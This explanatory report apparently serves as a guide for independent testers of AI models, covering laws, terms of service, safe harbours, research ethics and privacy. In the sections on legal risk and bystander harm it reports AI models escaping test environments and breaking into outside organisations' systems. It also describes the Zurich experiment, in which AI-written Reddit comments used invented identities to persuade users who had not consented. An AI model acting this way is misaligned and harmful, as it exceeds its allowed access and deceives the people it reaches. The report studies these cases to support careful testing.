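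| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much as in California, after amendments | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary |
| Great American AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Licensed verification organisations | Not law; lapses in early January 2027 unless this Congress passes it |
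| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier developers | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Not law; Anthropic promised in October to rewrite part of it |

The EU's AI Act regulates providers, the companies that put models on the market. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to have outside evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search early and find no qualified evaluator. A tester who modifies somebody else's model could become a provider, but the European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a modification that uses about a third of the computing power used to train the original, which few people outside the AI industry could afford.

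California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risk, including any use of third parties. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The state's emergency services office must also accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, so an outside tester can report one but has no duty to do so.

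Under the White House accord, each company promises to control its models' risks, have an internal team check those controls, have an outsider assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to oversee the results (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The White House also announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

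Trump said he might appoint a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Amodei was more cautious after the meeting, saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

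Five of the six companies had made a similar promise before. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and three others agreed to security testing done partly by independent experts, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Nvidia joined them that September. The new accord calls for outsiders to assess a company's controls, which they could do without checking any scores published by the company or anyone else.

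The draft by Obernolte and Trahan is stricter. A licensed organisation would audit whether a developer obeys the act and judge whether its precautions are adequate. The draft defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose gross revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $50 million in the previous year. An individual tester would not qualify on either count. The draft could still help testers, because giving a third party a model to assess would not count as deploying it. A developer could therefore offer early access without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

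Anthropic's draft is the only one of these texts known to put a direct duty on evaluators. They would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The duty would apply only to evaluators who register to check the companies' models, not to someone who posts a score from an ordinary account.

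Safety advocates attacked the draft, partly because evaluators could certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) also objects that the government would have to persuade a court to block a model, and that the court would decide "without deference" to the independent evaluators. The draft would override some state laws too, including those on third-party evaluation. Anthropic defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic later conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough.

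The federal government also reviews some frontier models before release, under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June. In September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Trump to publish the framework, which the government had kept confidential. While it stays confidential, an outside tester can't find out what government reviewers count as a pass, or whether their result contradicts the tester's own.

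Requiring audits by law does not guarantee useful ones. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but it appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Its companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, adds that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Extending such mandates to individual testers would add paperwork long before it improved their claims.

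### What can happen to someone who publishes a false claim?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims made in the course of business. In April 2025, it brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose content, slightly above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

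According to the FTC, the underlying model was suited only to academic writing, although Workado sold it for all kinds of text. Such a detector could do well on student essays but fail on the blog posts and marketing copy that customers wanted to check. The final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company also had to keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and send the FTC compliance reports.

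Workado was making claims about its own product, but the same law could apply to an outside tester who uses a false score to sell something, such as a rival tool or a consulting service. If an AI company pays a tester or gives them free credits to promote its model, the FTC's endorsement rules would also require the tester to disclose the connection. A hobbyist with nothing to sell is mostly outside the FTC's authority. Even with businesses, the agency pursues only a few cases and doesn't check claims in advance.

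Universities and research funders have their own procedures for handling misconduct. The US federal definition covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and requires proof that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Falsification includes leaving out results so that the record misrepresents the research. A scientist who hid nine failed runs and published the tenth as the only one might be guilty of it. Honest error doesn't count, so using a faulty grading script by mistake would not be misconduct.

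These procedures are slow and often confidential. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data behind a widely reported paper on AI and scientific discovery by a former doctoral student, and asked for it to be withdrawn from the public server that hosted it. MIT cited student privacy law and did not publish its review, so readers did not learn exactly what was wrong with the paper. There is usually no committee to complain to if a tester has no university, employer or grant.

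A company can also sue for defamation over a false statement of fact that harms its reputation. The closest precedent for a product tester is *Bose v. Consumers Union*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1984. A magazine had written in 1970 that the sound of individual instruments through a Bose loudspeaker "tended to wander about the room". Bose argued that the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers. The trial court agreed that the sentence was false, but Bose lost because it had not shown that the magazine knew the sentence was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

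That standard applies to public figures, which would probably include any well-known AI company in a dispute about its models. It protects an American tester who makes an honest mistake, but not from the cost of a lawsuit, and the Bose case took more than a decade. Other countries' laws can be harsher on the tester. In England, a company must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious financial loss, but the publisher must then prove that the statement was true or rely on another defence, such as public interest.

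The rewritten claim about M-2 and office leases would be fairly safe under any of these laws, because it gives the score, the sample and the limits. "M-2 is hopeless" is probably opinion, which is also hard to sue over. A specific accusation is riskier, such as saying that the developer faked its own score when the tester's only evidence is a failed re-run.

### How can the testing itself break the rules?

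The main AI companies' terms of service, which apply to every account, have typically barred users from getting around safeguards, evading usage limits, reverse engineering the service or using its output to build a competing model. OpenAI's consumer terms have also barred extracting output automatically, which rules out running a benchmark by script in the ordinary chat product. The programming interface is meant for automated use, so it is normally the right choice for testers.

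Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission. Lawyers call these bans DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s embarrassed the database company Oracle. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 limits them by voiding clauses in standard contracts that stop individual customers from publishing reviews or "performance assessments". The Act doesn't give customers a right to test in ways the terms forbid.

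The most likely penalty for breaking the terms is losing the account. Reid Southen, a film artist, found in late 2023 that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of film scenes. Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results, and again after he opened a new account. Suspension can end a study halfway, and it stops the tester from re-running tests for anyone checking the results.

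Breaking the terms is not automatically a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer did not violate the main federal computer-misuse law by looking up a licence plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a subscriber who asks a question the terms forbid has not gained unauthorised access. Someone who returns under a false name after a ban has a weaker defence.

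Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but it isn't clear that a test for racial bias counts. At the 2024 workshop reported by Stanford HAI, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said laws written for software security need to explicitly cover bias, discrimination, toxicity and other harmful outputs.

A newer legal risk is that an AI agent may break into outside systems during a test. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino. OpenAI faces a class action over its models' attack on Hugging Face. Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's computer-misuse statute and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. If a court agrees, an individual who gives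 an agent web access and a hacking task could face the same argument with far less money for lawyers. Testers can avoid most of this risk by running such tests on a simulated network with no outside connection.

Under copyright law, testers need permission, or a legal exception such as fair use, to publish other people's exam questions, a requirement the MIT team failed to meet. American law also forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, with an exemption for good-faith security research. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a separate exemption for testing generative AI for problems such as bias. It found that researchers' difficulties came mostly from terms of service and account bans, which an exemption could not change.

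### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Companies create most of these obstacles themselves, so they can remove them by making promises. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes two. A legal safe harbor would be a company's promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbor would be a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work.

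The second promise is harder to keep because software bans many accounts before anyone reviews them. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers in advance, so that companies could not favour friendly ones. They also suggested that companies could explain suspensions and offer a fair appeal. More than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed a letter in support. Several companies already had legal safe harbours at the time, but mainly for conventional security research.

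A safe harbour protects testers, but they also need to know where to send a finding. At the workshop, Carlini said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model's programming interface, because the flaw affects the developer and every company that builds on the interface. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for coordinated flaw disclosure, modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities. It includes a process for settling disputes over whether something is a flaw, which arise more often over biased or unsafe answers than over a broken password check.

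In March 2025, Longpre and a larger group developed these ideas in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard report form, rules of conduct for testers, AI company disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a coordination centre to pass each report to everyone it affects. The centre would help most with flaws shared by many models, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

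The most complete safe harbour adopted since then is in the EU Code of Practice. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not

- deliberately disrupt the service,
- deliberately misuse confidential user data,
- create a significant risk to public safety,
- use their findings to threaten anyone, or
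- ignore the company's published disclosure procedure.

That procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. The promise covers only models with systemic risk, and only evaluators the company accepts under criteria it must publish. An individual may apply, but someone who just opens an account and starts testing is not clearly protected. Meta refused to sign the Code.

HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. It binds only the companies that adopt it. They agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, to refrain from legal action over it and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms.

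Reward programmes still mostly cover security. Google launched one for its AI products in October 2025, paying up to $30,000, but excluded attempts to make a model produce forbidden content and told people to report those through the product's feedback button. No US federal statute appears to protect good-faith AI testing in general.

A developer's safe harbour cannot protect a tester from legal claims by third parties. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computer during a test, the hospital can sue the tester regardless of what the developer has promised.

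Testers don't need to disclose most capability claims to the company before publishing them. A tester who finds that M-2 gets lease dates wrong, for example, can publish the result right away. Disclosing to the company first makes sense when publication could help somebody do harm before a fix is ready.

### Why do developers keep limits?

A company sees only text, so it can't tell a researcher's attempt to get bomb-making instructions from a criminal's. If claiming to do research were enough to prevent a ban, criminals would claim it too. There is also no agreed list of whom to trust. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the workshop that the field lacked clear frameworks for judging which outside evaluators are trustworthy, and in which areas.

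Companies also want to prevent distillation, in which competitors copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A large benchmark run can resemble this on a smaller scale, since both use scripts to send thousands of similar questions.

These problems justify some limits better than others. Screening testers makes sense when they want to probe a model's knowledge of viruses, but much less sense when they want to test its arithmetic or check it for bias, since a bad actor would gain almost nothing from those tests. Developers also have an interest in keeping out people who might embarrass them, which is the best argument for having someone else do the screening.

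### Which routes are open to an individual?

| Route | What it offers | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | The version that ordinary users see | Hidden instructions and tools, unannounced updates, limits on automated use |
| Programming interface | Control over settings, automated runs and full records | The tester pays, and the developer can close the account or retire the model |
| Researcher programme | Free credits, and sometimes permission for tests the terms forbid | The developer chooses the participants and sets the conditions |
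| Open weights | A copy that the tester can keep, run offline and modify | Large models need expensive hardware, and the strongest models are not available |

The programming interface is enough for most tests of ordinary ability. The invented lease test cost $38 and broke no plausible rule. The tester should still save a dated copy of the terms, because companies revise them and anyone who later checks the results may have to follow a newer version.

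Researcher programmes matter more for long or sensitive studies. OpenAI has offered selected researchers up to $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic has run a similar scheme for work on AI safety. Ahmad described three kinds of outside work at OpenAI: a network of testers who look for new risks, assessments by specialist bodies such as government AI institutes, and support for independent research. An individual has a realistic chance of joining the network or getting research support. Anyone who plans to attack a model's safeguards should get written permission first, and publish the conditions attached to it.

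With open weights, nobody can suspend the tester's account or change the model halfway through a study. The licence may still restrict some uses, but a checker can download the same file years later. Sarkar's study, by contrast, depended on models that the provider withdrew within weeks. Results from an open model apply only to that model, so a tester who wants to make a claim about a closed one has to test it through its developer or a company the developer has authorised, and accept their terms.

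## What ethical rules apply to testing AI models?

A tester can obey the law and the company's terms and still treat people badly. Most tests involve only a tester and a model, so there is little opportunity for this. Ethical questions arise when a test involves other people, such as volunteers whose scores are compared with the model's, forum users who read a model's comments, or a business whose computers an AI agent can reach.

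Much of modern research ethics goes back to *The Belmont Report*, which a US national commission wrote in 1979. One of the scandals behind it was the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left poor Black men with syphilis untreated long after an effective treatment existed. The report's three principles are respect for persons, beneficence and justice. *The Menlo Report* (2012) applies them to research on computers and networks and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest.

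Suppose a tester wants to compare model M's debt advice with that of human advisers, and asks 40 people in debt to rate unlabelled answers from both.

- **Respect for persons** means that people take part by choice and know what they are agreeing to. The tester should tell them that an AI wrote some of the answers, that the advice may be wrong, and that they can stop at any time. People who are less able to decide for themselves, such as children, need extra protection.
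- **Beneficence** means keeping the risks low and making sure that the likely benefits justify them. Somebody might act on bad advice, so the tester could use invented debts instead of the participants' own, and correct any errors at the end.
- **Justice** concerns who bears the burden. Clients of a debt charity would be easy to recruit, but the commission warned against choosing people just because they are available or easy to manipulate.
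- **Respect for law and public interest** means finding out which laws and contracts apply, being open about methods and risks, and taking responsibility for the consequences.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

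In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers assigned each suitable new post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software generated 16 drafts for each post, had a model pick the best, and usually waited about 15 minutes before posting it.

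Counts of the comments vary. The researchers reported commenting on 1,061 posts. The forum's moderators counted about 1,700 comments (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, *Washington Post*). The archive that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release contains 1,532 (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026, *How Far Did They Go?*). The team started with 34 accounts but lost 21 within two weeks to shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from other users.

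Users did not know that they were in an experiment, that AI had written the comments, or that a model had profiled some of them. The commenters' life stories were also invented. One account claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape, another to be a Black man, and a third to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the archived comments included a claim about personal identity. Although users had not given informed consent, the instructions to the models stated that they "have provided informed consent", according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

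The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. But the researchers excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. The comparison also depends on no other users having had help from AI.

The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But by the university's account, Ho reports, the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers broke those rules and told users nothing while the experiment was running. *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (The Atlantic, 2025) reports that the committee had no power to reject a study. Approval means little without that power, so readers who see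 a claim of ethics approval should check whether the committee could have refused.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and proposed to debrief the users. The moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish. After more than a month without agreement, the moderators told the forum themselves on 26 April, without naming the researchers.

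The university had by then given the lead researcher a formal warning. But it told the moderators that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). After the public outcry, the university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would coordinate with online communities before such experiments. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

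As a result, nobody can properly check the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people on the forum. Jaidka and Ahmed could analyse the wording of the released comments, but the archive doesn't show which model or condition produced each one.

### Could the researchers have asked first?

The researchers argued that users had to be unaware of the experiment, because people may react differently when they know somebody is studying them, and a real propagandist would not ask permission. They also said the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules and that they had checked every comment for harm. They considered their 10 to 15 daily posts negligible on a forum that gets about 7,000 a day.

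Realism matters in persuasion tests because artificial conversations can give a very misleading idea of how persuasive AI is in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot in everyday life. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, of the kind used in most earlier studies, shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

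But this experiment also weakens the Zurich team's defence, because it hid the persuasion from people who had signed up to take part. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) came closer to the situation on Reddit, since its participants did not know whether they were arguing with a person or an AI, but all of them had given informed consent. OpenAI had earlier tested its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, without experimenting on the forum's users.

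None of these designs fully reproduces a public forum where nobody suspects a study. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may go ahead without consent only if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, there is no other scientific way to answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. They must also tell people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission too, just as a researcher needs a school's permission to run a study there. She thought posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she admitted she might not have foreseen it.

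The researchers could have asked the moderators without alerting the users. The moderators say they would have refused, but expecting a refusal is not a good reason not to ask. The invented identities are even harder to defend, because the researchers could have told the models not to claim personal experiences and still measured how persuasive they were.

### When is a test research on people?

The Common Rule is the main set of US regulations on research with people. It is based on the Belmont principles, and institutional review boards enforce it, according to *Four principles*, a chapter of the textbook *Bit by Bit*. Under the definition quoted in *The Menlo Report*, a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. The 2018 revision of the regulations kept the core of this definition.

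The words "about whom" limit subjects to the people the data are about. If M reads 100 leases from a public database, the data are about M. Two lawyers who write the answer key are probably not subjects, because they supply expertise and nobody is studying them. But if 20 lawyers answer the same questions so that the tester can compare their scores with M's, the scores are data about those lawyers. The Reddit users were clearly subjects, since the researchers intervened in their discussions and recorded how they responded.

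Research on old public posts is harder to classify, and following the rules may not satisfy the people who wrote the posts. A British-led team collected and anonymised posts from a Reddit forum on schizophrenia for a paper in *Current Psychology*. Forum members objected that nobody had asked for their consent, and the paper was retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*.

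A study with human subjects may not need a full review. Review boards can class low-risk studies as exempt, as those at Yale and Columbia did with the experiment by Velez and colleagues. But *The Menlo Report* warns that boards may lack the technical knowledge to recognise the risks of computer research and may wrongly exempt it. It recommends considering whether an activity could harm anyone, including people who don't count as subjects.

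These rules and principles are not equally binding:

| Source | Force | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Binding regulation | Mainly research funded by the US agencies that adopted it |
| Rules of a university or laboratory | Binding on those who work there or use it | Staff, students and visiting researchers |
| Rules of a website or forum | A contract or house rules, usually enforced by bans | Anyone with an account |
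| Professional codes | Depends on the profession | Members |
| The Belmont and Menlo reports | Principles and guidance | Any researcher who chooses to follow them |

Institutions can be much stricter or more lenient than the general principles. *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty* reports that a laboratory at ETH Zurich, in the same city as the Reddit researchers, strictly forbids deceiving participants. *Altruistic punishment is connected to trait anger, not trait altruism* explains that the study did not seek committee approval because a German psychologists' code makes it optional. EPIC (2012), a privacy group, criticised the Menlo principles as unenforceable and urged the US government to follow existing privacy laws instead.

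An individual who pays for their own test usually falls outside the Common Rule and has no review board to consult. They could repeat the Zurich experiment, and the forum's moderators might be the only people able to stop it.

The simplest solution is to redesign the test so that it needs no participants, for example by using invented conversations. If the test does need participants, the tester can work with a university researcher whose ethics board will review the plan. Some commercial boards review outside studies, but their fee may be far more than the cost of the test itself.

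For a low-risk study, a careful written assessment may be enough. The tester lists everyone the test could affect, what could go wrong and how to respond, then asks someone with no stake in the result to review it. The reviewer should be able to stop the study, a power the Zurich committee lacked. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research lists free guides that can help, including *Internet Research: Ethical Guidelines 3.0* and the PERVADE data ethics tool. The tester should publish the assessment with the results. If a study deceives people, recruits children or is likely to distress participants, the tester should not run it unless an independent board has reviewed it.

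### Harm to bystanders

The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models. The same summer, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) and CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

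Outside testers can cause the same kind of harm. The contractor Irregular builds simulated networks so that AI companies' models can practise hacking safely. Centers (2026) reports in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* that some of these networks turned out to be connected to the real internet.

The organisations that the models broke into had not agreed to take part in any test, and nobody was studying them, so they were not research subjects in the usual sense. *The Menlo Report* still calls for researchers to protect people who are "not targets of research yet are impacted". It accepts that some useful research carries risk. For instance, a researcher studying live malware may accidentally infect other computers despite several layers of protection. The researcher has to weigh that risk against the benefits and plan for the worst case.

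There seems to be no binding standard yet for containing AI agents during tests by individuals. Three precautions follow from the Menlo principles and the 2026 incidents:

**Isolation.** Before starting a hacking test, the tester should try to reach an outside address from inside the simulated network to confirm that it is closed. The test environment should not contain real passwords or customer data.

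The tester needs to record network traffic on a separate machine that the model can't alter. A person or program should watch the run and stop it at the first sign of contact with an outside system.

**Notification.** *The Menlo Report* recommends preparing a list of people to contact if something goes wrong. If a model reaches somebody else's system, the tester should stop the run, save the logs and immediately tell the owner what happened and when. If the owner is hard to identify, the company hosting the system may be able to help. *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already disclosed a breach before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. A victim that doesn't know the source of a break-in may waste days looking for a criminal. The tester can publish an account later, and should leave out details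 that would help somebody repeat the attack.

Most individuals will never run a hacking test, but testing an ordinary agent can also cause trouble for businesses. If a tester asks M to plan an evening out, it might book a restaurant table that nobody will use. An agent comparing prices could send dozens of messages to a small shop, and the owner would waste an afternoon answering them. Testers can avoid this by using a copy of the website or by asking the business for permission first.

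### What testers owe the people involved

People who write questions for a test should know how the tester will use them, who is paying, and whether an AI company will see them. Many FrontierMath contributors did not know that OpenAI was funding it, and the MIT team used exam questions without permission. *The Menlo Report* says that consent to one use does not extend to another. A teacher who lets a tester use an exam once has therefore not agreed to let the tester publish it or sell it as training data.

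People in a human comparison group also need to give consent, but the tester doesn't have to tell them everything at the start. The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information if the study truly requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and the researchers have a suitable plan for debriefing participants. Researchers must still answer direct questions truthfully.

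Testers can ask for consent in plain language without revealing a study's hidden purpose. The consent form for *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative AI conversations, told people that they would talk to an AI, could stop at any time, and would not learn all the details in advance. The researchers explained the hidden purpose afterwards. Testers who expose people to false claims also have to correct those claims. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), everyone the AI had tried to persuade of a conspiracy theory received a corrective debriefing before leaving.

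**Pay.** *The Hidden Puppet Master* paid $12 an hour, or about $4 to $6 for a session of 20 to 30 minutes. That may be reasonable for a simple online task, but not for a lawyer's professional work. However, the Belmont Report warns that an excessive reward can pressure people into taking risks they would otherwise refuse. Low pay can also distort the results. If 20 lawyers rush through a set of leases because the fee covers only ten minutes' work, M will look better than it should. Participants who leave early should be paid for the time they gave, or they aren't really free to stop.

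**Disturbing material.** Tests of whether a model will produce violent or sexual content require somebody to read it. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers labelling such text for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and that all four workers it interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them. A tester who hires people to read such content should warn them in advance, let them skip items without losing pay, and limit how long they read without a break. Software can sort the outputs first so that people read only the uncertain ones. A tester who works alone needs similar limits and somebody to talk to.

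**Criticism.** Before publishing a serious criticism of a test, a checker should normally send the findings to the people who ran it and allow perhaps a week for a reply. No general law requires this, but it is fair and often catches mistakes, as METR found when it sent Anthropic its draft review. The checker should publish or link to the reply, but should not let the other side block the criticism. For a small, obvious error in a public file, such as a question with a missing diagram, a public note is enough.

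Criticism should also address the work rather than the people who did it. The Atlantic reported that one of the Zurich researchers wrote to a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats, and asked him to keep their identity secret for the safety of their family. The moderators had explained in detail what was wrong with the experiment without naming anyone.

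## How is privacy protected when models are tested and results checked?

Someone checking a test's results usually needs its prompts, answers and logs. These can contain a customer's address, a patient's symptoms or the names of the tester's files. A test can also expose the developer's model and the tester's unpublished questions, which are secret but not personal.

| Whose information | How a test can expose it | Simplest protection |
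|---|---|---|
| People named in prompts | The tester pastes in real e-mails, contracts or medical notes | Use invented people |
| Users of a chatbot | Somebody studies their conversations | Study fewer conversations, and limit who can read them |
| People whose data a model has memorised | A prompt makes the model repeat part of its training text | Describe the output without printing the details |
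| Human participants | Their answers and scores go into the results | Publish totals for the group |
| Testers | Logs record account names, e-mail addresses and folder names | Use a separate account and an empty folder |
| The developer | An auditor receives a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Run the test on the developer's machines or on secure hardware |
| The tester, as author of secret questions | Every run sends the questions to the company hosting the model | Agree that the company will not keep them, or use secure hardware |

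Testers can come across memorised data by accident. In 2023, a team that included Nicholas Carlini asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It sometimes began reproducing passages from its training data, and 16.9% of the outputs the team tested contained memorised personal details. A model can also produce false claims about real people. When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself, it produced a false story that he had murdered two of his sons. A tester who published that answer with the man's name would spread the accusation.

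### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person, even if it is already public. It exempts purely personal activity, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that such an exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page. A hobbyist who posts transcripts online is in much the same position.

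A tester first needs a **lawful basis** for using personal data. For an individual tester, the realistic choices are consent and legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, the tester has to identify the interest, show that the test needs the data, and weigh the benefit against the effect on the people concerned. Data about health, religion or politics needs a further justification, such as explicit consent.

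**Minimisation** means using no more personal data than the test needs. In the invented test of office leases, M-2 needs the dates but not the names of the people who signed, so the tester should remove the names before sending the leases to the provider. A tester who sends personal data normally needs a data-protection contract with the provider, and a legal ground for the transfer if the servers are outside the EU.

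The GDPR relaxes some rules for scientific research with proper safeguards. Researchers can reuse data collected for another purpose, store it for longer, and skip notifying each person if that would take disproportionate effort. Privately funded work can count as research, but a casual test with no plan or method might not.

**Deletion** is the hardest duty to combine with checking. A tester must delete or anonymise personal data once the purpose no longer requires it, and normally has a month to respond to an erasure request. Researchers can refuse a request if erasure would seriously impair the research. But someone who tries to check the results two years after publication may find that the logs have been deleted. The tester can therefore state a deletion date in the plan and tell readers how long the full records will be available.

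When names in a dataset are replaced with codes, the GDPR still applies to anyone who can link the codes back to people. The Court of Justice held in September 2025 that the same data may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to make that link. The tester would therefore still have duties under the GDPR, while a checker who received only the coded files might not.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its health privacy rules cover hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but usually not someone testing a model with a letter that a patient gave them. California's main privacy law applies to businesses above certain sizes, such as those that handle the data of 100,000 people or households, and it excludes much public information. An American hobbyist would therefore seldom have a legal duty over the names in a public lease, although those names are personal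 data in the EU. Americans can still sue someone who publicises their private affairs, and the Common Rule covers much university research.

### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The best-documented example of outsiders examining chatbot conversations is the lawsuit The New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023. Other news organisations later brought similar cases. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, which meant looking at what it had written for users who had no involvement in the lawsuits.

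The news organisations originally asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones, which would have let the company under examination choose the evidence. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Judge Sidney Stein upheld earlier orders rejecting that proposal.

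In its objection, OpenAI (2025) cited an article by the law professor Paul Ohm, who argued that data cannot be both useful and perfectly anonymous. Stein was not persuaded. He found the users' privacy interests weaker than those in an earlier wiretap case, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. A European regulator would probably not reason that way, since people keep their rights under the GDPR when they give their data to a company.

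OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. At a hearing in January, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions a week later. In a request for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that this version still masks many of their own names and web addresses, which they needed to search for their articles. Before personal details are removed, whoever is removing them should ask the checker which words the check depends on.

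Deletion may have distorted the sample too. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 after a processing error. People who delete their chats may well use ChatGPT differently from people who don't, so the replacements could have changed the results even if OpenAI picked them fairly.

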